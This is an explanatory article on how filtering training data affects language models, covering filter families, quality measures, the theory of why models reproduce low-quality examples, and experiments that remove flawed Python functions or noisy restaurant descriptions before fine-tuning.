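# Training text generators on filtered and unfiltered data: how models copy low-quality examples and what filtering changes

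## Training data, filters and measures of quality

A text generator is a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, called the pool. Most of the pool comes from the web, and much web text is poor, including spam, menus, false statements and careless code. Before training, developers therefore usually run the pool through a filter, which is any rule or model that decides which examples stay.

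Researchers disagree about how much filtering helps. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that filtering with a model was key to assembling a good training set, whereas *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that for language models "no filter can be the best filter". The disagreement is partly real and partly due to studies using "quality" and "better" to mean different things.

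### How a text generator learns from examples

During training, the model receives a stretch of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal weights so that this token becomes more probable. Then it moves one token along and does the same again. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss, the average negative log probability of the true next tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it for a passage with $T$ predictions as

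$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

With natural logarithms, a true token with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. To produce text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again to predict the next token.

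Nothing in this procedure marks a document as good or bad. The right answer is whatever token the document happens to contain. Take an invented web page:

> Home | Hotels | Login. The capital of Australia is Sydney. Cheap Sydney hotels. Cheap Sydney hotels. Cheap Sydney hotels.

Suppose a web page starts with a menu, says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and repeats one sentence three times. Training on this page makes a model more likely to produce "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", a menu at the top of a page, and a third copy of a sentence after two copies. The model also learns useful things from the page, such as English word order and the fact that Sydney is connected with Australia.

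One page has a tiny effect, and other pages pull the other way. Suppose that across the whole pool "Canberra" follows those words 80 times and "Sydney" 20 times, with nothing in the surrounding text to separate the cases. The loss is then lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, and a generator that samples from those probabilities will make the mistake one time in five. (Real pages do contain clues, such as the menu and the hotel spam, and a model may learn to use them.)

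The training described so far is pretraining, the first and longest stage, which uses very large amounts of general text. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is a much shorter stage that starts from the pretrained weights and continues on examples of the task or behaviour the developer wants, such as questions paired with good answers. It can use the same loss as pretraining, with only the data changed. But a bad example has more influence in a small dataset, and in fine-tuning it also shows the model how to respond. A two-line answer to a hard question does little harm as one web page among billions, but in a set of a few thousand example answers it teaches the model to be brief.

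### What "low quality" covers

The faults that make text low-quality have little in common. Some text is garbled. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) mentions scraped documents that contain only spaces, and machine-generated spam. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, list menus, stray JavaScript and errors from converting web pages to plain text. They also single out repetition, because language models are known to get stuck repeating themselves, and removing very repetitive pages may reduce this.

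Other faults occur in text that looks fine. A well-written sentence can contain a factual error, as the one about Sydney does. Insecure code may run correctly and still let an attacker into the database. A thin answer is fluent and on topic but contains almost no information. Toxic language can be grammatical, even eloquent. Jurafsky and Martin treat filtering for safety as a separate task from filtering for quality. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a recent pipeline for web data, adds incoherent narratives, inconsistent arguments and passages that break off. Simple surface checks cannot reliably find these three faults.

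"Quality" can also mean something quite different. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an example as high-quality if spending training budget on it improves the target objective, given the model's current state. By that definition a page has no fixed quality, since it could help one model and be useless to another. The definition is sensible for someone with a budget to spend, but it doesn't show whether anything is wrong with the page.

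Almost every pool of training text called "unfiltered" has already had some cleaning. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Weber and colleagues describe their RedPajama-V2 dataset as raw and unfiltered, but they started from text that Common Crawl had already extracted from the pages, kept five languages, and ran the result through an existing pipeline called CCNet. CCNet also ranks pages by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts them, but Weber and colleagues kept pages of every rank. Li and colleagues also call their 240-trillion-token pool unfiltered, and they extracted the text themselves from the original HTML.

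Two "unfiltered" baselines can differ by more than a good filter adds, because their text was extracted in different ways. Li and colleagues applied the same rules to text from three extraction methods and trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on each. They averaged scores over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Common Crawl's own extracted text gave 20.7, and two stricter extractors gave 24.1 and 24.5. At the same model size, their best quality classifier added 2.7 points to its baseline.

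### Three families of filter

**Fixed rules** compute a simple statistic for each page and compare it with a threshold. The best-known set comes from DeepMind's 2021 work on its Gopher model. According to Xu and colleagues, these rules keep a page only if it has 50 to 100,000 words, a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters, and no more than 30% duplicated lines. The Gopher rules also check for very common words such as "the" and "of", which appear in almost all ordinary English prose but are often missing from lists of keywords.

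Thresholds used to come mostly from people looking through the data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) chose them more systematically in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They computed over 50 statistics on two portions of one 2013 crawl, one of which had produced worse models than the other. They set thresholds where the distributions differed clearly, which gave 16 candidate rules, then trained models to test each rule and kept three. One drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

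Such rules are cheap and anyone can read them. They also throw away good text: *propella-1* (2026) cites a finding that the standard ones remove 18% of high-quality tokens, and points out that punctuation rules fail in languages that do not mark the end of a sentence. The invented hotel page would fail on length and on repetition. A longer and tidier page with the same mistake about Canberra would pass. (Length also turns up in fine-tuning, where some researchers pick the longest answers on the theory that they are the most thorough.)

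**Quality classifiers** replace hand-written rules with a small model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual inputs: a trusted set of good text, a pool of documents to filter, and the share of the pool to keep. The classifier learns to tell the trusted set from the pool and scores every document, and the filter keeps the top-scoring share. The score measures how closely a document resembles the trusted set, which may or may not reflect how free of faults it is.

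GPT-3's filter is an early and well-documented case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier trained to tell a trusted set of text from unfiltered Common Crawl. The trusted set was made up of Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Because Common Crawl contains good pages as well as bad ones, the classifier learned to separate trusted text from typical text. It was a logistic regression on word counts, so shuffling a page's words into nonsense would not have changed its score.

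The rule for keeping a page had a random element. Each document had a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and it stayed if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with parameter $\alpha = 9$ came out above $1 - s$. For the version of the distribution in the software they used, the chance that a draw exceeds $x$ is $(1+x)^{-9}$, so

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and about 1 in 500 at 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that looked unlike the trusted set, so they let a little junk through by design. They chose $\alpha$ to match the spread of scores that the classifier gave to WebText itself. The procedure cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, roughly 400 billion tokens. They also gave extra weight to the trusted sources during training, going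 through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered crawl. As evidence that the filter worked, they reported a lower loss on a range of outside texts.

Later classifiers vary this method. Li and colleagues dropped the random draw and kept the top 10% of pages by score. Their trusted set combined instructions and their responses with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. With the same type of classifier and the same cut-off, replacing a trusted set that imitated GPT-3's with this one raised the score on their 22 tasks from 37.5 to 41.0.

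**Scores from a judge model** are ratings of text by a large language model. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using a prompt that focused on school-level knowledge. Rating all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken far too much compute, so they trained a small model to predict the ratings. They ran it on the full dataset and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left about 1.3 trillion tokens.

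This shows that the families overlap. *TBDFiltering* (2026) calls the arrangement student-teacher filtering, and the student differs from a quality classifier only in where its labels come from. Pipelines also combine the families. *CuraWeb* first applies fixed rules and then drops any page whose model score for writing, coherence, completeness or safety is too low, which reduces 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

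### Four measures of the result

The most direct measure is the defect rate, which is the share of texts in a large sample of the generator's output that contain a specified fault. Measuring it requires a set of prompts and a way to detect the fault, such as a security scanner for code or a person who checks facts. The defect rate shows whether a generator reproduces its bad examples, but pretraining researchers seldom use it. Penedo and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Weber and colleagues all use other measures for their main comparisons.

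A model's loss on a chosen set of texts is precise and takes little compute to measure, but the result depends on which texts are chosen. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic writing better than one trained on the broader FineWeb data, but predicted general web pages and Reddit worse. If the test text contains junk, a model trained on little junk will predict it poorly, and it is not clear that this matters.

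Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. A typical benchmark is MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options each, on which guessing scores 25%. Filtering FineWeb for educational value raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%. On most such tests, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers and takes the highest, as Brown and colleagues describe, so the model does not write anything. The scoring method can affect how models compare. Weber and colleagues found that their own 7-billion-parameter model fell behind others on tasks scored by probabilities but did about as well on tasks where it had to generate the answer.

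The last measure is preference. People, or a judge model, compare two responses and pick the better one. The result is a win rate, which reflects only what the judge notices. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model and corrects for length, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a win rate of 16.6%, compared with 10.4% for Google's Gemma-Instruct.

These measures can move in opposite directions for the same model. Weber and colleagues trained small models on one crawl, with and without applying the Gopher rules and removing near-duplicates. This cleaning raised average benchmark accuracy from 36.4 to 37.6 but worsened perplexity on Paloma, a test collection from many kinds of source, from 31.1 to 34.5. They attribute this partly to Paloma's breadth. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which choosing pages by writing style gave the lowest perplexity but hardly any gain on benchmarks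 over choosing at random.

Filtering out one fault can make another more common in the remaining data. In an invented example, a pool of 1,000 programming answers contains 200 that are garbled, 100 that are fluent but contain insecure code, and 700 that are sound. A repetition rule removes 190 of the garbled answers and nothing else. If we assume for simplicity that the model reproduces each fault as often as it occurs in training, garbled output falls from 20% to 1.2%, but insecure output rises from 10% to 12.3%, because the same 100 insecure answers are now in a pool of 810.

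Filtering can lower a model's loss without changing its accuracy. Suppose that, on a multiple-choice question, a model trained on unfiltered data assigns a probability of 0.40 to the right answer, 0.20 to the best wrong answer and 0.20 to a stray menu. If filtering removes the menu, the other probabilities grow in proportion, and the first two become 0.50 and 0.25. The loss on the right answer drops from 0.92 to 0.69, but accuracy stays the same because the right answer was already ahead. A judge who compares the two models' answers will probably prefer the filtered model's, since garbled text is easy to spot, and won't penalize its extra insecure answers unless the judge reads code with security in mind.

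## Theory: when a model copies bad examples and when it sets them apart

In the simplest case, a model reproduces each fault exactly as often as the fault occurs in its training data. This requires a perfect fit to the data, an empty prompt, and sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. Real generators depart from this case in ways that can make bad text rarer or more common.

### Why the best fit includes the bad text

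Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training texts is bad. Let $g(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ among the good ones and $b(x)$ its probability among the bad ones. The training distribution is then a mixture:

$$p(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,g(x) + \varepsilon\, b(x)$$

If a model assigns the probability $q(x)$ to each text, its expected loss, summed over a whole text, is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

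The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that this term is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The best possible model therefore reproduces the mixture exactly. If 5% of the training texts are bad, 5% of the texts it generates without a prompt will be bad too. In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

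A model that left out the bad texts would have a very high loss, because $-\log q(x)$ grows without limit as $q(x)$ approaches zero. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that giving zero probability to a single example makes the whole loss infinite. Giving probability to bad text that isn't in the pool raises the loss much less. If a pool is entirely good and a model puts 5% of its probability on bad text, its loss rises by only 0.05. If 5% of the pool is bad and the model gives bad text a total probability of one in a million, its loss rises by 0.49, nearly ten times as much.

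*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) describes this as an emphasis on recall (covering everything in the data) over precision (producing only good samples). As a side effect, a model that cannot identify exactly which words are impossible in a given place must give all of them a little probability, according to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022). Some of the low-quality text a generator writes may therefore resemble nothing in its training data.

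Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset used to train models that write news headlines, and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the source text, such as the day of the week. A standard model had an average loss of 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the rest. To reduce the higher figure, a model has to learn to add facts that the source text doesn't contain.

### How a prompt changes the rate

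A prompt is evidence about which kind of text comes next. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the continuation is bad are the odds before the prompt multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{good}\mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{b(\text{prompt})}{g(\text{prompt})}$$

If 5% of the training text is bad, the odds of bad output start at 1 to 19. A prompt that is ten times as likely to appear in bad text as in good text, perhaps because it is full of spelling mistakes, raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. A prompt that is ten times as likely to appear in good text lowers the probability to about 0.5%. The average is still 5% if prompts occur as often as they do in the training data, but a developer will see more bad text than that if users write carelessly and less if they write tidily.

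Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this arithmetic on real models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers written in the character of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They also varied its internal activations directly. A formula that adds the logarithms of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, with a few constants fitted to the data, predicted the held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. Each extra example counted for less than the one before, though, so the full ratio should not be multiplied in again for every clue in a long prompt. The personas differed in attitude and not in quality, and the study gives no likelihood ratio for badly written prompts. (Researchers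 have also observed directly what models do with flawed prompts.)

The generator also bases its predictions on the text it has already written. One garbled sentence makes another more likely, because garbled sentences tend to occur together in the training data.

### What low-temperature sampling does

Developers rarely sample from a model's probabilities unchanged. A common adjustment is temperature, a number $T$ that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The program raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

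$$q_T(v) = \frac{q(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u q(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and three different wrong answers have 20% each. The squares are 0.16 for the right answer and 0.04 for each wrong one, so the right answer rises to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. If all the wrong pages make the same mistake, that mistake has a probability of 60% and a square of 0.36, and the right answer falls to 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

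| Temperature | Right answer, against three errors at 20% each | Right answer, against one shared error at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote among the training examples, so it can make a generator better than its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They first proved that sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot produce this improvement. If several players contribute equally to the data, a perfectly fitted model chooses each move with the average of their probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best player's.

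They then trained 50-million-parameter models on human games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonably but make different blunders.

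The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' errors were too similar, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the other two. This fits the table above, but the comparison covers only three datasets.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places. They then simulated sources that were each right about some of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these sources. With 100 sources that were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources.

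Krestnikov (2026) tested the case of a shared error in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Small models were trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one training set the errors were random, and in another they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. When 86-million-parameter models took the most probable token at every step, they solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the shared rule.

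Krestnikov also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. Copying the training frequencies would give 50%. The figure was 48.8% with a shared rule and 59.0% with random errors, so training itself removed a little of the random error before any change of temperature. One false rule of a different design also lost some probability, which Krestnikov cannot explain. When the shared rule made up 60% of the training solutions, the models ranked the wrong solution above the right one in 72% of pairs.

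Context can help a model when a majority vote fails. Abreu and colleagues also simulated sources that each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough such sources, the model became accurate, because most of what it read on any subject came from sources that knew it.

At very low temperatures, a generator almost always takes the most probable token. Aboulalaâ notes that a generator that always does this writes flat text and tends to fall into loops. Raising the temperature makes implausible tokens more likely. If they together have a probability of 3% at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then conditions the rest of the text on it. Most developers therefore combine a moderate temperature with a rule that discards the least likely tokens.

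### Why model size matters

To use the clues in a prompt, a model must represent both kinds of text and distinguish them. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate what happens when it can't by fitting a single bell curve to data that form two separate groups, one valid and one not. The curve with the lowest loss peaks between the groups, so even its most probable output resembles neither. Lowering the temperature would not help, since it would only concentrate the output on that peak.

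Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto give a more general account in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They replace the language model with a single matrix that turns an input vector into a predicted output vector. The data come from $k$ tasks, which could be good text and various kinds of junk, and task $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$. Its outputs are $u_i v_i^\top X$ plus random noise $\xi$, where $X$ is the input and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are fixed vectors. Inputs from different tasks lie in perpendicular directions, so an input always reveals which task it belongs to. The matrix has rank $r$, which limits how many independent patterns it can hold and stands for the size of the model. The lowest achievable error is then

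$$\min_{U,V}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|Y - UV^\top X\|^2 \;=\; \sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\xi\|^2$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are the two factors of the matrix, each with $r$ columns, and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_\rho$ are the strengths of the $\rho$ independent patterns in the data, in descending order. If $r$ is at least $\rho$, the sum is zero. The matrix then fits every task as well as the noise allows, and the junk doesn't harm the predictions for good text. If $r$ is smaller than $\rho$, the matrix can't capture the weakest patterns.

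Suppose a matrix has to fit two tasks, one good and one bad, whose inputs and outputs have length one and whose outputs are perpendicular. A rank-two matrix fits both, while a rank-one matrix keeps only the more common task. If 5% of the data are bad, the rank-one matrix drops the bad task, which adds 0.05 to the error and leaves good text unaffected. If 60% are bad, it learns the bad task and drops the good one, which adds 0.40. If the outputs overlap in direction without being identical, the best rank-one matrix is a compromise that gets both tasks partly wrong. Filtering can therefore help a small model a great deal when most of the data are bad, and do nothing for a large one.

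The proposition covers linear prediction with unlimited data and perfectly separable inputs, a setting very different from a language model trained on web pages. The researchers proposed it after the fact to explain experiments in which large enough models came to do better when trained on unfiltered text.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), an older paper on noisy labels, leads to a similar conclusion. It considers a dataset in which $m$ people label every example, and compares training on all the labels with training on the majority vote. If the model can represent how people make mistakes, the variance of the learned classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ with all the labels but only to $1/\sqrt{m}$ with the vote. If it cannot, extra labels stop helping when the model trains on all of them, while training on the vote still improves at the slower rate. Cleaning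 the labels therefore helps when the model misrepresents people's mistakes, but otherwise increases the classifier's variance.

### Odd inputs and wrong answers

A bigger model can help only when something in the input, meaning the text so far, distinguishes bad text from good. A few words into a page of shuffled words, a capable model can tell that the page is not ordinary prose, and what it learns there need not affect its predictions elsewhere. Mohri and colleagues contrast this with a wrong answer to an ordinary input, using the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen". The words before "Copenhagen" are the same as on a page that gives the right answer. If nothing else on the page differs, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the model gives the wrong answer as often as the training pages do, and a bigger model only matches that frequency more exactly.

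Krestnikov ran a version of this on real text by consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models were trained on equal amounts of original and altered text. When given new paragraphs paired with their altered versions, they preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

Many real errors fall in between. The mistake on the invented hotel page comes with clues, so a clean question reduces that page's influence. But there are no clues at the start of a document. When Mohri and colleagues added pages of shuffled words to a training set, a model with 330 million parameters predicted web text better on average, but this advantage disappeared on the first token of a page. They do not expect larger models to behave differently.

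They also work out when a filter helps with wrong answers. In their simplified model, the probability of an answer is its share among the training examples that resemble the question. Let $P$ be the share with the right answer, and let the filter keep a fraction $k_r$ of the right examples and $k_w$ of the wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

$$-\log\!\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{k_w}{k_r}\right)$$

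This is positive only if the filter keeps right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones. With the earlier split of 80% Canberra and 20% Sydney, a filter that keeps 90% of the right pages and half of the wrong ones raises the probability of "Canberra" to 88%. A strict filter for polished style might keep 10% of the right pages and 20% of the wrong ones if the wrong ones were better written, and the probability would fall to 67%. If 99% of the pages were right to begin with, even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.01. Mohri and colleagues think much of the web is close to this last case, based on a small keyword search covering four exam subjects.

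### Errors that come from clean data

Removing every false statement from the training data would still not make a generator accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept that models copy errors from their data ("garbage in, garbage out") and consider this too obvious to need a proof. Their theorems cover models trained on error-free text.

The argument turns a generator into a classifier. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. If $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid ones, then

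$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{classification error rate} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies at that threshold. Training on the usual loss tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

If a person's birthday is not in the data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false and gets half of the mix wrong. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

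For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and more if the data also contain errors. A model can avoid such mistakes by answering "I don't know", but after pretraining alone it will do so only about as often as its training text does. Filtering can make the problem worse. If a filter discards a low-quality page that is the only one to give someone's birthday, the model has to guess.

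## Experiments that remove bad examples and inspect the output

The most direct way to test whether bad examples cause bad output is to train two copies of a model, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset without its bad examples. Researchers then give both copies the same prompts and count the faults in each copy's output. Few studies do this, and most of those that do concern code, summaries or short descriptions, where a program or a trained reader can check for a specific fault.

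A model's output can resemble its training data without the data having caused its flaws. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports a strong correlation between "code smells" in models' code and those in human code (signs of poor design, such as functions with too many parameters), and suggests that the training data cause the smells in models' code. But a complicated task could lead both a person and a model to write a complicated function, whatever the model was trained on.

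### Deleting flawed Python functions

A team of researchers ran a comparison using the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing code. They started with about 4.4 million Python functions from open-source projects, each with a short description. Semgrep, an analyser that looks for known patterns of bad code without running it, flagged 219,723 of the functions (4.98%). Typical faults were opening a file without stating its text encoding, sending a web request with no time limit, and building a database query in a way that lets an attacker change it. Another 37,253 functions (0.84%) were not valid Python.

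The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without the flagged and invalid functions, each for one pass through the data. Both copies then wrote the same 551,641 functions from their descriptions and opening lines. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the full-data model and 2.16% of those from the clean-data model. For example, both models wrote a working function to hash a vehicle's listing number, but the full-data model used MD5, an old algorithm that is no longer secure, while the clean-data model used SHA-256.

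Cleaning the data did not visibly reduce coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the full-data model solved 51% and the clean-data model 50%, compared with 39% for the model before fine-tuning. The one-point gap is one or two problems, and a test this small could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points. On the much larger set of 551,641 functions, 11% of each model's answers matched the original function exactly, which is some evidence against such a loss.

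### What the odds ratio of 6.37 means

Because both models answered the same prompts, the team compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the full-data model wrote a flagged function, and $c$ the number on which only the clean-data model did. The odds ratio for matched pairs is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{b}{c} = 6.37$$

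Let $b$ be the number of prompts where only the full-data model wrote flagged code, and $c$ the number where only the clean-data model did. The two flagged rates imply that $b - c$ is about 20,400, so $b$ must be about 24,100 and $c$ about 3,800. Both models wrote flagged code on roughly 8,100 other prompts. The clean-data model therefore avoided flagged code on about three quarters of the prompts where the full-data model wrote it.

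The team describes the result as six times higher odds of getting a low-quality function from the full-data model. Someone choosing between the two models would be misled by that figure. The ordinary odds ratio, calculated from the overall rates, is

$$\frac{0.0585/0.9415}{0.0216/0.9784} \approx 2.8$$

and flagged functions are 2.7 times as common in the full-data model's output.

The test gives a p-value below 0.001, and with half a million prompts, luck in the choice of prompts is not a plausible explanation. But the team trained each model only once, so the p-value doesn't cover variation from retraining the same model with another random seed. That variation is unlikely to explain a fall of more than half, though it could easily explain a smaller one, such as the drop in invalid code from 7.13% to 6.68%.

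### How far the result supports copying

The full-data model's 5.85% is close to the 4.98% in its training data, but copying doesn't seem to explain all of its faults. Best-practice faults, such as the missing text encoding, occurred about 3.7 times per 100 functions in the training data and 3.3 times per 100 in the output. Maintainability faults rose from about 1.4 per 100 to 8.7. The team traces most of that increase to two mistakes that people rarely make: leaving off the parentheses that make Python call a function, and writing an "if" statement whose two branches do the same thing.

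Cleaning the data reduced even these faults. The counts below are calculated from the published totals (73,251 faults for the full-data model and 22,466 for the clean-data model) and each type's share of them.

| Type of fault | Full-data model | Clean-data model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
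| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

So a fault can depend heavily on the data even if it is much more common in the output than in the data. But the serious faults in the table, security and correctness problems, fell least.

A bigger weakness is that the study used Semgrep both to filter the training data and to score the output. The clean-data model may have learned to write code that Semgrep doesn't flag, which isn't necessarily better code. Two members of the team checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and agreed with 97.75% of them, so false alarms are rare, but that check doesn't measure how many faults Semgrep misses. Other analysers also flag different things. Earlier researchers using PyLint found at least one issue in 39% to 97% of the functions in three Python datasets, most often bad indentation or overlong lines. Scoring the output with a second analyser would have made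 the result much stronger.

Deleting flawed functions also changes which tasks the remaining functions perform. For example, only code that opens a file can omit the file's encoding, so the deleted functions probably included a disproportionate amount of code that handles files, web requests and databases. The cleaned set was only about 6% smaller, so the difference in size is unlikely to matter much, but a fairer comparison would replace each flawed function with a sound one that does a similar job.

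Several things could explain the 2.16% that remained. The likeliest is pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the model wrote flagged functions 7.09% of the time, and one pass over clean code may not have undone all of its earlier habits. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check this, because the company's pretraining data are not public. Some prompts may also invite the fault: a description that asks for an MD5 hash leaves a model little choice, and the 8,100 prompts on which both models failed may include many like it. Other faults could be plain mistakes by a small model. Semgrep's false alarms would account for very little. Training a model from scratch on clean code would show how much comes from pretraining, but the team did not do this. (Other researchers have tested the same link from the opposite direction, by adding insecure code on purpose.)

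### A second test with three code models

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with larger models and a different analyser, SonarQube, which detected 203,180 code smells in a public dataset of about 450,000 Python functions. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the affected functions, which removed 91.6% of the smells. They then fine-tuned three models of 6.7 to 16 billion parameters on the original dataset and on the rewritten one, and had each write 1,000 functions.

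| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After original data | After rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

About two thirds of the smells in the dataset were names that broke a convention, a fairly trivial fault. Without these, the counts for the three models still fell from 75 to 23, 43 to 18 and 55 to 11.

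In this experiment cleaning also made the models more accurate. When they had to fill in a missing line of code, the share of their answers that passed the tests was 6 to 10 percentage points higher after training on the rewritten data than on the original. The Semgrep experiment found no such gain. Rewriting may explain the difference, since the fine-tuned models learned from code written by a strong model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and could have learned more from it than how to avoid smells. In 50 projects that came with tests, about 9% of the rewrites changed what the code did. As in the Semgrep experiment, the same analyser selected the faults and scored the result.

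### Descriptions that leave facts out

The clearest result for ordinary prose comes from a small task with older models. In the E2E dataset, the input is a list of facts about a restaurant, such as its name, area and price range, and crowd workers wrote a sentence or two to express them. They often left a fact out or changed one. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, measured this with the slot error rate, where a slot is one fact in the input:

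$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{added} + \text{missing} + \text{wrong}}{\text{number of slots}}$$

The rate in the training data was 17.69%. A script repaired examples by correcting the input and leaving the text alone. If the list put a café by the riverside but the worker had written "city centre", the script changed the list to "city centre". The model then trained on the same kind of sentences as before, but paired with facts that matched them.

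A standard model had an error rate of 15.94% on the original test inputs when trained on the original data, and 0.97% when trained on the corrected data. Both figures are averages over five training runs, whereas the code experiments were not repeated. Nearly all of the errors were omissions. Correcting only the examples with missing facts reduced the rate to 2.61%, while correcting only those with added facts reduced it to 13.09%.

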